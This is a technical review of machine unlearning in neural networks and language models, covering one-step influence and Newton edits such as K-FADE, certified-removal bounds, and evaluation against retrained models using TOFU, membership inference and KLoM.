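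*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It starts with the gradient of a test example's loss at the final model parameters and works backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how changing the weight of each example in that batch would have affected the final loss, then carries the gradient back another step. Adding up each example's contributions across steps gives the derivative for every training example at once.

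MAGIC uses a linear approximation to predict how removing training data changes a model's test losses. It was tested on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 by removing random sets of 1 per cent of the images and retraining with the same initialization and batch order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods, and the predictions also had the right magnitude. Results were similar for a language model with two billion weights. Because MAGIC is also linear, linearity cannot explain why the earlier methods failed for small removals. The comparison doesn't separate the remaining causes, because those methods also approximate the curvature. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of removed data rose towards 20 per cent, where the effect of removal is no longer linear.

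MAGIC can't replace the edit because it predicts losses and doesn't produce new model weights. It also takes three to five times as much computation for each test example as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by handling many test examples together. The training run also has to be smooth, so that small changes to how much each example counts in training have predictable effects. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying method, modifies training procedures to make them smooth.

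Editing a model instead requires the derivative of all the final weights with respect to one forget set. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* approximates this derivative with vectors it stores for each example, which it computes by propagating the example's gradients forward through training rather than propagating a test gradient backward.

### Training in several stages

Large models usually go through several training stages on different data, which makes their final weights depend on the order of the stages. This dependence is the basis of the theorem by Yu and colleagues against repeated gradient ascent. For two models that saw the same datasets in opposite orders, the squared distance between their predictions is, after enough ascent steps, at least a constant times

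(1 + ρ)^(2t),

where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the step size and the forget set. With ρ = 0.1, fifty steps multiply this lower limit by about 14,000.

Yu and colleagues describe the result as an "impossibility triangle". No unlearning method can use only forget-set gradients, work without knowing the training history, and match retraining at the same time. In 13 of the 15 combinations of language model and method they tested, unlearning had the least effect when the forget set came last in training.

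One-step edits fall outside the theorem, but a similar calculation for linear regression shows what they do to the difference between two such models. Take a direction in which the total curvature is σ, of which the forget set supplies σ_F and the retain set σ_R. The damped influence step multiplies the difference by

1 + σ_F/(σ + γ),

which lies between 1 and 2. A single step can't make the models diverge exponentially, but it doesn't bring them together either. The Newton step with the full retain-set gradient multiplies the difference by γ/(σ_R + γ). With γ = 0.1, this factor is about 0.01 where σ_R is 10, and 0.99 where σ_R is 0.001. The Newton step therefore erases most of the effect of training order in steep directions and preserves it in flat ones.

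The contradiction arises because Yu and colleagues compare both models with a single retrained model. If each model had its own reference, retrained through the same stages in the same order, the two references would differ and the contradiction would disappear. However, the developer would then need to know the order of the stages, which means giving up one of the three properties in the triangle.

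### Guarantees for networks

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, extend certified removal to losses that are not convex. They take a damped Newton step and then add Gaussian noise to the weights, as Sekhari and colleagues did for convex models. Their bound on the distance to the retrained model rests on three conditions. Training keeps the length of the weight vector at or below a limit R, the Hessian changes by at most K per unit of distance, and γ is larger than the size of every eigenvalue of the retain-set Hessian. If μ is the smallest of those eigenvalues, the edited weights lie within

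2R(KR + γ)/(γ + μ)

of the retrained ones. The theorem defines the full-data and retrained models as the best possible weights within the limit R, though Zhang and colleagues also extend the method to training that stops early.

This bound is too loose to be informative for a typical network. Two weight vectors of length at most R are at most 2R apart, so the unedited model is already within 2R of the retrained one. The bound improves on 2R only if μ is greater than KR, which requires substantial positive curvature in every direction. With R = 10, K = 0.1, γ = 5 and μ = −1, the bound is 30, while the unedited model is guaranteed to be within 20. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a bound of 30 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 130 to each weight, although the whole weight vector has a length of at most 10. The bound is also the same whether one example is deleted or thousands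 are.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method outperforms other unlearning methods under a relatively loose privacy budget. Their measures on three datasets include membership inference attacks and the time a model needs to relearn the removed data. Both measure closeness to retraining indirectly. The method needs little memory because it estimates the inverse-curvature product with LiSSA and never stores a Hessian.

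*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* avoids inverting the Hessian, so it needs neither a convex loss nor a converged model. It requires a loss with continuous second derivatives and assumes that the retrained model uses the same initialization and batches as the original. Under the same conditions as earlier second-order guarantees, its error bound for m deletions from n examples is proportional to mρⁿ, with ρ below 1, whereas the earlier bounds are proportional to m²/n². In a network, negative curvature can undermine this advantage. Each update multiplies the stored shift by about 1 − ησ, where η is the learning rate and σ is the curvature. This factor exceeds 1 when σ is negative, so errors can grow as training continues.

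A model retrained from a new seed could also be much further from the edited digit classifier than the measured 0.90. For a network with 11 million weights and 50,000 training examples, the stored vectors take up 2.2 terabytes at four bytes per number, while a full Hessian would take up 484 terabytes.

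## Editing a language model in one step

Large language models meet none of the conditions behind the guarantees for convex models, so researchers have to test how closely a one-step edit matches retraining. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested a method called K-FADE in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. On a standard test using a model with seven billion weights, one K-FADE step produced a model that was very close to the reference model by one measure but clearly different by others.

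### How K-FADE computes the edit

K-FADE changes only the weights in a language model's feed-forward layers, which hold about half the weights in a typical model. A one-step edit goes as follows:

1. Run the retain set through the model and fit the two K-FAC matrices for each layer. Together they approximate G_R, the Gauss-Newton matrix averaged over the retain set.
2. Compute g, the average gradient of the loss on the forget set.
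3. Add damping and apply the inverse, which gives r = (G_R + γI)⁻¹g.
4. Normalize the length: s = α·r/√(g·r), where the developer chooses the step size α.
5. Add s to the weights.

Apart from its scale, r is the damped Newton step with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. McKinney and colleagues also derive this direction without considering retraining. Suppose a developer wants to raise the loss on the forget set while changing the model's predictions on retained text as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. This divergence is zero when two models predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more. For a small step s, its average over the retain set is about ½ sᵀG_R s, and among all such steps with the same average divergence, the one along G_R⁻¹g raises the forget-set loss most.

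The same direction therefore works for both removal and suppression. A step of the length given by the influence formula is meant to reach the retrained model, while a longer step increases the forget-set loss further.

### A tuned length instead of a derived one

Step 4 discards the length that the influence formula gives. Doubling g doubles both r and √(g·r), so s stays the same. For example, if the measurements are 1, 2, 3 and 10, with w = 4, removing the 10 should move the weight by −2, and removing the 3 should move it by +1/3. The average retained curvature is 1 in both cases, so the normalized steps are −α and +α. The edit moves the weight equally far whether it removes a typing error like the 10 or an ordinary measurement like the 3, so no single α is right for both.

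Normalization makes the edit easier to control. Without damping, the predicted divergence on the retain set is always α²/2, so a given α means roughly the same disturbance for any forget set. Normalization also limits the damage from flat directions, because the step can't be longer than α/√γ. In the main experiment, McKinney and colleagues used γ = 10⁻⁸, which without normalization would barely limit a step in flat directions. They tried values of α from 0.0025 to 0.011, so their steps had a length of at most 110.

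The prescribed step may also be too short for text that a model has memorized. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of 0.999, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is only −0.001, compared with −0.5 at a probability of 0.5. Extrapolating from such a small slope can badly underestimate how far retraining would move the weights. The earlier model with two weights was an extreme case, in which the influence step did nothing.

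The published results therefore test the direction of the influence edit, with a length found by experiment.

### TOFU and Forget Quality

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) supplies a retrained model for comparison. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so a language model can't have learned about these authors before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a Llama-2-7B model on all 4,000 pairs for five epochs raised its ROUGE score on a sample of the questions from 0.36 to 0.98. ROUGE here measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's answer.

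The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data. The reference is a second model fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on only the remaining authors. "Retraining" on TOFU means repeating only the fine-tuning, not the much longer pretraining.

Forget Quality compares the edited model with this reference using the Truth Ratio, which Maini and colleagues compute for each question about a removed author. For example, one question asks for the main genre of an invented writer, Carmen Montenegro, and the right answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers of similar form, such as romance. The Truth Ratio is the average probability the model assigns to the wrong answers divided by the probability it assigns to the paraphrase, with all probabilities adjusted for answer length. Using a paraphrase keeps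 memorized wording from inflating the probability of the right answer. A model that retains information about the author tends to have a low ratio.

The edited model and the reference each produce one Truth Ratio per question. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios, and Forget Quality is the test's p-value. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally treated as a clear difference. When Maini and colleagues compared the unedited Llama model with the reference for 20 removed authors, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

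A second score, Model Utility, covers the retained authors, real authors and general facts. It is the harmonic mean of the ROUGE score, the probability of the correct answer and the Truth Ratio on each of the three sets, so one very low value pulls the score down.

### One step on Llama-2-7B

The table gives results for K-FADE and several iterative methods, first for 5 per cent of the authors and then for 10 per cent. SimNPO is a simplified version of negative preference optimization. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on retained examples. McKinney and colleagues ran SOUL, which uses diagonal curvature, only on the larger forget set.

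| | Forget Quality | Model Utility | ROUGE, retained authors | ROUGE, removed authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.40 / 0.41 |
| K-FADE, one step | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| SimNPO | 0.63 / 0.02 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.33 / 0.37 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 / 0.0003 | 0.40 / 0.07 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.07 |
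| SOUL | – / 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | – / 0.58 | – / 0.45 | – / 0.02 |

K-FADE has the highest Forget Quality on both forget sets, but its lead on the smaller one is less than the p-values suggest. With 200 questions, p-values of 0.87 and 0.63 correspond to largest gaps of about 6 and 7.5 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. On the larger forget set, with 400 questions, the gaps are about 4 points for K-FADE and 11 for SimNPO, a substantial difference.

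The iterative methods' objective may cause some of their trouble. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) proves for linear regression that gradient difference generally misses the retrained model even when it converges, whereas the Newton step reaches it exactly. In the example with four measurements, giving the 10 a weight of −0.5 in the training loss moves the minimum to 0.4, well past the retrained value of 2.

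### Where the edited model differs from the reference

The largest mismatch is on the authors the model was supposed to keep. Their ROUGE score fell to 0.61 and 0.52 in the two cases, while the reference scored 0.98. The base model had scored 0.36 before it learned about any of the authors, so the edits undid about 60 and 75 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning. This drop has little effect on Model Utility, because retained-author ROUGE is only one of its nine components. Scores on real authors and general facts stayed much closer to the reference, at 0.85 to 0.91 compared with 0.89 to 0.95.

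This loss is far greater than the quadratic approximation predicts. At the largest step size that McKinney and colleagues tried, the predicted divergence, α²/2, is about 0.00006, and a change that small would leave the model's answers almost the same. Their code may scale the curvature differently from the formula, which could explain part of the gap, but the approximation is also poor for memorized answers. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.999, and an edit lowers that token's score by 5. The curvature is almost zero before the edit, so the approximation predicts a divergence of only 0.012. The probability actually falls to 0.87 and the divergence is 0.13, about ten times the prediction.

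The edited model scored 0.31 and 0.32 on the removed authors, below both the reference and the base model. A lower score here means a worse match to the reference. The reference scores about 0.4 because its answers are normal sentences that share some wording with the correct answer, even when the facts are wrong. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) treats scores far below the reference as a sign that a model's answers are mostly nonsense.

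K-FADE's answers were sometimes nonsense. When asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, the reference and K-FADE models each produced a different plausible but made-up name. When asked which genre that author writes in, the reference model answered horror, while the K-FADE model produced a garbled string that kept repeating the author's first name. The Truth Ratio can miss this kind of damage because it scores prewritten answers, not text the model generates. McKinney and colleagues found SimNPO generally the most fluent of the methods they compared.

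### Choosing the step size without a retrained model

McKinney and colleagues ran K-FADE with a range of step sizes and reported the run with the highest product of Forget Quality and Model Utility. They selected the runs for the other methods by the same rule, though they kept SimNPO's default settings for its loss. Computing Forget Quality requires the reference model, so a developer can't repeat this selection without already having a model they could release instead. The reported scores are therefore closer to the best that the direction can achieve than to what a developer would get on a first attempt. They are also somewhat optimistic because the same scores were used to choose the runs.

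A developer could instead choose α on trial forget sets, as with the damping. One way is to fine-tune another TOFU model without ten of the retained authors. The trial set has to resemble the real one closely. Normalization has removed the automatic adjustment to gradient size, so a step size that suits two obscure authors may be wrong for twenty well-known ones.

Judging unlearning by the forget-set loss alone is riskier. Zhao and colleagues used several methods to make a small MNIST classifier forget one class of digits, and matched each resulting model's forget-set loss to that of the retrained model. The models' predictions still differed considerably from each other and from the retrained model's. Models whose weights were about equally far from the retrained model's also behaved differently.

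Zhao and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require retraining. In linear regression, deleting the forget set changes the prediction for an example with features x by

xᵀH_R⁻¹g_F,

which is the Newton step multiplied by x. A developer can compute this from the full-data model and see which retained examples the deletion will affect most. A large value for a retained author would be a warning that the facts about this author are hard to separate from the ones to be removed. In a network the formula holds only for small changes, so it is better suited to spotting difficult forget sets than to setting α.

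### Which curvature matrix works best

To test how much the curvature matters, McKinney and colleagues took single steps on Phi-1.5, a smaller language model, with 10 per cent of the TOFU authors as the forget set. They swept the step size for five versions of the edit, using K-FAC, EK-FAC, EK-FAC also fitted on the forget set, a diagonal matrix and the identity matrix. They compared how much Forget Quality each version gained for a given disturbance on the retain set.

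K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both did much better than the diagonal matrix. The diagonal version could also reach a high Forget Quality, but only with steps that seriously harmed the rest of the model. The written ranking omits the identity matrix, which served as a baseline with no curvature information. EK-FAC's small advantage over K-FAC contrasts with Hong and colleagues' results on tiny networks, where EK-FAC usually ranked training examples better. However, EK-FAC was less sensitive to the choice of damping.

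The influence step uses curvature fitted on all the data, while the Newton step uses curvature fitted only on the retain set. Fitting on all the data generally made the edit do more damage outside the forget set. For a single example in linear regression, the two steps differ only in length, so normalization would make them identical. For a group of examples, the influence step falls short most in the directions where the forget set supplies most of the curvature. Normalization then lengthens the whole step, including the parts that affect retained data.

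### SOUL and the diagonal approximation

The best-known attempt to use curvature for unlearning in language models before K-FADE was *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an iterative method. The researchers first tried a one-step influence edit on a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on TOFU. It lowered accuracy on the removed authors only from 85.25 to 84.25 per cent and raised accuracy on the retained ones from 85.75 to 86. They attribute this failure to the approximations in the influence formula and to taking only one step. But K-FADE also takes one step and changes the model a great deal, so the small gradients of memorized answers could be another cause.

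SOUL instead takes many steps over five epochs. At each step, it divides a running average of the gradient by a diagonal curvature estimate and caps the result so that a weight with almost no curvature can't move far. It aims to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. In the version based on gradient difference, accuracy fell to 10.25 per cent on the removed authors and to 72.25 per cent on the retained authors.

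Jia and colleagues report a forget quality of 1.00 for this model, while McKinney and colleagues measured 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, mostly because the two groups define forget quality differently. Jia and colleagues compare the model's Truth Ratios on the forget and retain sets, and subtract the p-value from 1. Their score is therefore higher when the model treats the two sets differently, and it involves no retrained model. SOUL's answers about removed authors consisted largely of repeated symbols, which explains the ROUGE score of 0.02. This fails the retraining standard because the retrained model gives fluent wrong answers.

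### Cost compared with retraining

On TOFU, the most accurate version of K-FADE saves no time on a first request, because fitting EK-FAC on the whole retain set took about as long as fine-tuning the model again in the Phi-1.5 experiment. K-FAC is faster because it skips a pass over the data. Fitting EK-FAC on fewer examples also saves time, and with 900 examples it took about as long as SimNPO, which makes ten passes over the forget set. McKinney and colleagues recommend these faster options as the best compromise between speed and accuracy.

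They also point out that a developer can compute the curvature in advance, which makes each request very fast. But the stored matrix would then include the curvature of the data the next request removes, which their own comparison found harmful. The damage should be small if each request covers only a little of the data. TOFU's rules pose another difficulty. Maini and colleagues ask that the work of unlearning grow in proportion to the forget set, but fitting the curvature over all the retained data takes the same time whether the forget set contains two authors or twenty.

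One-step editing could save much more computation for pretraining data, where retraining could mean processing trillions of tokens again, while a sample of the retained text might be enough to estimate the curvature. Fitting the curvature estimate is feasible for larger models. McKinney and colleagues timed it for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using 1,000 text sequences and eight H100 processors, and the time grew roughly in line with model size. They measured only speed and didn't edit the models.

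To suppress hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues used eight steps instead of one and refitted the curvature before each, so those results aren't evidence about a one-step edit. Bui and colleagues had also used repeated updates for language models. After McKinney and colleagues' edit, just 200 steps of further fine-tuning brought back nearly all of the suppressed biology knowledge, though adding the saved edit to the weights a second time removed some of it.

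### Later work in 2026

Published comparisons between a one-step influence edit and a retrained language model still seem to cover only models with up to about seven billion weights, and only data from fine-tuning. The closest later result, *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026), uses a different kind of edit. It collects the inputs that a layer receives on forget-set and retain-set text, and sets a target for how the layer's outputs on the forget-set text should change, usually to lower the scores of words typical of that text. It then solves a penalized least-squares problem to find the change in weights that comes closest to this target while leaving the outputs on retained text almost unchanged.

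GROM's solution uses the inverse of a matrix of averaged layer inputs, which is much like one of the two K-FAC factors. But the developer sets the target by hand, and the calculation doesn't estimate how training on the forget set changed the weights, so the results look like suppression. When GROM removed 5 per cent of the TOFU authors from a Llama-2-7B chat model, the model's ROUGE score on those authors was 0.05, compared with 0.39 for the reference. Its overall score was 0.79, higher than the reference's 0.71, which is possible only because the score keeps rising when a model forgets more than it would through retraining.

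Batorski and colleagues also tested two models fine-tuned on long texts. On BBC news articles, the edit took about 20 seconds and reduced word-for-word recall of the removed articles to 15.7, close to the retrained model's 20.8. But the score for knowledge of the retained articles dropped to 26.4, about half the retrained model's 53.8. On the Harry Potter novels, the edited model came closer to the retrained one on retained material, scoring 65.6 compared with 74.5. It still scored higher than the retrained model on knowledge of the removed novels, 36.9 compared with 28.9, even though it reproduced less of their text.

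*Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) returns to K-FAC but treats the one-step solution as a first proposal. It restricts the edit to a chosen part of the weight space, tests the proposal on the actual model, and then adjusts the weights to undo unnecessary changes without restoring what the edit removed. Because the method caps very large corrections, the paper notes, one iteration may remove only part of the target.

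## Checking the edited model against retrained ones

K-FADE's edited language model matched its reference on Forget Quality but reproduced far less of the correct wording about retained authors than the reference did. A developer who had computed only Forget Quality would have accepted the edit, so a sound check needs several measures. It also needs several retrained models, because networks retrained with different seeds produce different outputs, and nobody can expect an edited model to match them more closely than they match one another.

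### The procedure

The aim is to find out whether the edited model could pass for one more retrained model.

1. Before editing anything, choose the measures, the largest acceptable gap and the trial forget sets. The forget sets should resemble real requests, which often cover related examples instead of random ones.
2. Train several full-data models with different seeds. For each forget set, retrain several models without it, following the schedule that the company would use after a real deletion.
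3. Compute every measure between pairs of retrained models, separately on forget, retain and test data. This gives the spread that training noise produces on its own.
4. Edit each full-data model and compute the same measures between the edited and retrained models. Do the same for the unedited models.
5. Accept the edit if the edited models are about as close to the retrained models as those are to each other, on all three kinds of data.

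If the real model is too expensive to retrain, the developer can run the comparison on a smaller network, a sample of the data or only the fine-tuning stage, as TOFU does. A small trial can expose a coding error or badly chosen damping. But a good result on a small network may not hold at full size, since Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates generally agreed less well with retraining in larger networks.

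A handful of retrained models gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy varies between retraining runs. Even if the edit worked perfectly, the edited model's accuracy would fall outside the range of m retrained models with probability 2/(m + 1). This probability is one in three with five retrained models, and reducing it to 5 per cent takes 39. A single edited model just outside a narrow range is therefore weak evidence that the edit failed. The evidence is much stronger if several edited models all fall outside the range on the same side.

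The comparisons should also be between single models. Averaging the outputs of five retrained models removes much of their noise, so any single model, edited or retrained, is closer to that average than to a typical retrained model. Comparing the edited model with the average, but the retrained models with each other, would make the edited model look closer to retraining than it is.

### Scoring the unedited model

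Removing random examples often changes a network so little that doing nothing looks like successful unlearning. The tug-of-war score multiplies three factors, one each for the forget, retain and test sets, each equal to 1 minus the accuracy gap from the retrained model. In the random-removal test by Bui and colleagues, the unedited model was within 3.5 accuracy points of the retrained one on the removed images, so its forget-set factor was at least 0.965.

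Removing a whole class is a much better test than random removal. The retrained model then gets every image of that class wrong, so an unedited model that still recognises 87 per cent of them has a forget-set factor of 0.13 and a total score no higher than that. The accuracies that Bui and colleagues report for their cubic-regularized step give a score of about 0.94 for the class removal, which is better evidence of unlearning than their score of about 0.98 for the random removal.

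For any measure of distance from the retrained models, a developer can calculate how much of the gap the edit closed:

(D_unedited − D_edited)/(D_unedited − D_retrained).

D_retrained is the typical distance between two retrained models. A result of 1 means the edited model is as close to a retrained model as another retrained model would be, 0 means the edit brought it no closer, and a negative number means the edit moved it further away. If D_unedited is barely larger than D_retrained, the unedited model was already about that close, so the forget set can't show whether the edit works.

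### Accuracy, loss and divergence

The accuracy gap is quick to compute and reveals a ruined model at once, but it measures only whether the top answer is right. Two models that are both 90 per cent accurate can disagree on up to a fifth of images if they make their mistakes on different ones. Accuracy is also uninformative near zero. In a test by Zhao and colleagues on handwritten digits, a Newton step cut accuracy on a removed class to 0.5 per cent, but the edited model's average loss on that class was 2.97, compared with about 4.4 for the retrained model. The edited model therefore still gave the correct digit more probability than it should have.

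A matching forget-set loss isn't enough to show that an edited model behaves like the retrained one either. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao and colleagues also removed 200 random digits from training sets of 4,000. They tuned each gradient-based method until its forget-set loss was close to the retrained model's. The Newton step had nothing to tune. The table gives averages over ten seeds. Divergence is the KL divergence from the retrained model's predictions, and the attack is a simple membership inference attack, where 50 per cent accuracy is chance. IMU is a form of gradient ascent that weights each example separately.

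| | Forget loss | Forget accuracy, % | Divergence | Attack accuracy, % | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.173 | 94.0 | 0 | 48.9 | 90.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.172 | 96.1 | 0.057 | 49.7 | 90.4 |
| SimNPO | 0.176 | 90.4 | 0.053 | 49.0 | 90.4 |
| IMU | 0.178 | 97.2 | 0.106 | 50.7 | 90.1 |
| Newton step | 0.409 | 88.0 | 0.077 | 47.6 | 90.5 |

Test accuracy and attack accuracy barely distinguish these models. SimNPO and IMU have matching losses, but their divergences differ by a factor of two. SimNPO and gradient difference have almost the same divergence, yet one gets fewer of the removed digits right than the retrained model and the other gets more. The Newton step overshot, raising loss on the removed digits to more than twice the retrained model's while barely changing test accuracy. With stronger weight decay and a different retrained reference, its loss after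 random removals was close to the reference's, so the method doesn't always overshoot.

The results omit the unedited model, so readers can't tell how much of the original gap each method closed. The retrained model's divergence is zero only because Zhao and colleagues compare it with itself. Comparing it with a second model retrained from another seed would show whether 0.05 is a large divergence or ordinary training noise.

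Divergence accounts for all the probabilities a model assigns, but averaging it over images can hide a few severe failures. A mean of 0.05 over 200 images could come from a small divergence on every image, or from a divergence of 5 on two images and none on the rest. In the second case, the edit has failed for anyone whose record is one of those two. Reporting the 95th or 99th percentile alongside the mean can reveal such failures.

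### Why equal losses can hide different outputs

Zhao and colleagues derive the output gap exactly for linear regression. Suppose a developer minimises the retain-set loss minus ρ times the loss on one removed example with features x. Compared with the retrained model, the prediction for an input x_a shifts by

ρ·k_a·e/(1 − ρk), where k = xᵀH_R⁻¹x and k_a = x_aᵀH_R⁻¹x.

Here e is the retrained model's prediction for the removed example minus its target. The self-leverage k is large if the retained data only weakly constrain predictions for examples like x. The cross-leverage k_a measures how much a change at x affects the prediction at x_a. For the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 gives e = −8 and k = 1/3. With ρ = 0.5 the shift is −1.6, which gives the earlier result of 0.4.

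A single loss is not enough to tell how closely the edited model matches a retrained one. The formula shows that the same method can produce a small error on the forget set and a large one on a retained example with high cross-leverage. The error also grows without limit as ρk approaches 1.

The Newton step is exact in linear regression, but it was far from exact in the digit network. Zhao and colleagues measured the root-mean-square gap between the edited and retrained models' raw class scores on the forget set. For the Newton step, the gap was 0.455 after random removals and 0.728 after removing a class. For gradient difference, the gaps were 0.010 and 0.038.

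This comparison is strongly biased towards gradient difference. The reference came from 500 steps of the Adam optimizer on the retain-set loss, starting from the full-data weights. The gradient-difference runs also took 500 steps of Adam from those weights, and ρ averaged only about 0.001, so they were almost the same calculation as the reference. A fair reference would not share its starting point and optimizer with only some of the methods being tested. The result is therefore weak evidence of how either method compares with cold-start retraining.

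Leverage can still help a developer decide which examples to check. Zhao and colleagues computed approximate leverage scores for a Llama model with one billion weights before running any unlearning on TOFU. For three iterative methods, the scores predicted which retained questions would end up furthest from the reference, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. The predictions for the forget set were weaker. Simpler scores, such as the size of each example's gradient or its loss, usually predicted about as well or better.

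### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether the edited model still behaves differently on removed examples than on examples it was never trained on. The simplest attacks apply one loss threshold to every example, so they can miss a removed example that is naturally hard, because its loss can be high even if it still influences the model. An attack accuracy well below 50 per cent is also a problem, since an attacker can reverse the rule and identify removed examples by their unusually high loss.

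U-LiRA, a stronger test by Hayes and colleagues, judges each example separately. It collects outputs from many models that have unlearned the example and from many that never saw it, fits a bell curve to each group, and checks which curve makes the tested model's output more likely. If unlearning worked, the attacker can only guess, so the ideal accuracy is 50 per cent.

A ruined model can also hold the attacker to 50 per cent accuracy. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, describe an unlearning method that makes every model return the same constant output. The attacker then labels every example as unlearned, which is right for all the removed examples and wrong for all the unseen ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, gradient ascent reached almost 50 per cent but lowered validation accuracy by about 20 points. A membership test therefore needs to be paired with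 a comparison of the models' accuracy.

### Comparing each example across many models

Georgiev and colleagues propose a more direct measure called KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. An example's margin is how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. KLoM compares an example's margins under edited models with its margins under retrained models, so a constant classifier fails.

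The score compares 100 models retrained without the forget set with 100 models trained on all the data and then edited. For each example, the paper makes a histogram of the margins from each group and calculates the divergence between the two. A score of zero means a perfect match. Empty bins are given a probability of 0.00001 to avoid division by zero, which caps the score at about 12. The paper reports results separately for forget, retain and validation data, including the 95th percentile.

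KLoM is noisy when it is computed from few models. If one retrained model out of 100 lands in a bin that contains no edited model, that bin adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.00001), or about 0.07, to the score. With ten models in each group, one such model adds 0.92. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses ten models and ten bins, which takes far less compute but makes small differences between methods harder to interpret. Computing KLoM between two separate groups of retrained models shows how high the score can go by chance.

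The bins also have to suit the data. Georgiev and colleagues limit margins to between −100 and 100 and use 20 bins. Equal bins across that range would each be 10 wide, which is coarse when the margins in their examples mostly lie between −10 and 15. Narrower bins would detect smaller differences but need more models.

KLoM has limits whatever bins are used. It treats each example separately, so it can't detect changes in how answers to different examples vary together. It can also miss rare failures. An outcome that occurs in 1 per cent of edits has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing among 100 edited models, so a KLoM near zero can't replace a certificate with a small δ. KLoM is also hard to use on language models, because retraining 100 of them is rarely affordable.

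### What KLoM found

Georgiev and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient descent on the retain set, and SCRUB, which combines ascent and descent. They used two image datasets and forget sets of ten to several hundred images. These methods often scored worse overall than leaving the model unedited. In one case, the gradient-ascent settings that scored best on the forget set produced a model with 10.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.5 per cent after retraining. Gradient descent preserved accuracy but barely changed the model's outputs on the forget set.

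The older methods scored poorly even though the comparison favoured them. Georgiev and colleagues searched for each method's best settings on each forget set, using KLoM, the same metric they used for scoring. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) argues that choosing the best run separately for each case after seeing the evaluation biases the result. As with K-FADE's step size, the settings should be chosen on trial forget sets and the final score measured on different ones.

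None of the methods Georgiev and colleagues tested was a one-step influence or Newton edit. The closest evidence comes from their own method, datamodel matching, which predicts what a retrained model would output on a sample of the training data, then fine-tunes the full-data model to produce those outputs. For their main results, they based these predictions on 20,000 models trained on random halves of the data. They also tried TRAK, an approximation based on influence functions that took about a thousandth of the computation. This version was less accurate but still clearly beat the older methods.

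Influence estimates can therefore carry useful information about a retrained network's outputs. This doesn't show that a one-step edit would have scored well, because fine-tuning takes many small steps towards a target and can correct errors along the way. Georgiev and colleagues describe fine-tuning as more robust than changing the weights directly, but did not test the two methods side by side.

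In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues predicted the retrained outputs using only each removed example's effect on itself, ignoring its effect on other examples. Leaving out those effects made no difference for random forget sets, but it made the predictions much worse for groups of similar images. An edit that handles such interactions badly could therefore pass every test on random forget sets.

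The original training also affects how closely an edited model matches retrained ones. In the 2025 version of *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the true outputs of retrained ones, but still found large mismatches on the retained images of one dataset, with a 95th-percentile KLoM of 2.88. The figure fell to 0.62 when they trained the models with randomly cropped and flipped images, which reduces overfitting. A developer should therefore repeat the check after changing how the original model is trained, even if the unlearning method stays the same.

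### A high p-value is weak evidence of sameness

Forget Quality, the TOFU p-value, has a different weakness. A high value means only that the test didn't detect a difference. With 200 questions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold only when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is at least about 13.6 percentage points. With 400 questions, the gap must be at least about 9.6 points.

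Such a test can miss a complete failure for one person. Suppose a developer tries to remove ten authors, and the edited model matches the reference exactly on nine of them but retains everything about the tenth. Only 20 of the 200 answers differ, so the distributions can't be more than 10 percentage points apart and the p-value is at least 0.27. If the model retains one author out of 20, the p-value is at least 0.70, and either result would count as a pass.

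The test also pools all the questions. Swapping the edited model's scores on two questions would leave the distributions unchanged, so the test would not detect the swap. Because the 20 questions about each author are related, the 200 questions provide less independent evidence than the calculation assumes.

A more informative report gives the size of the gap and its uncertainty. With 400 questions, a measured gap of 4 points means the true gap could be as large as roughly 14. A developer who considers 5 points acceptable would need many more questions to show that the gap is that small. Separate results for each author, compared across several retrained models, would also reveal the author the edited model still retains information about.

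### What the final weights can't prove

A perfect match with a retrained model doesn't prove that a company deleted anything. Suppose a model's only weight is the mean of the measurements 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. Retraining without the 2 gives the mean of 1 and 3, which is also 2. Someone who inspects only the weight can't tell whether the company retrained the model or ignored the request.

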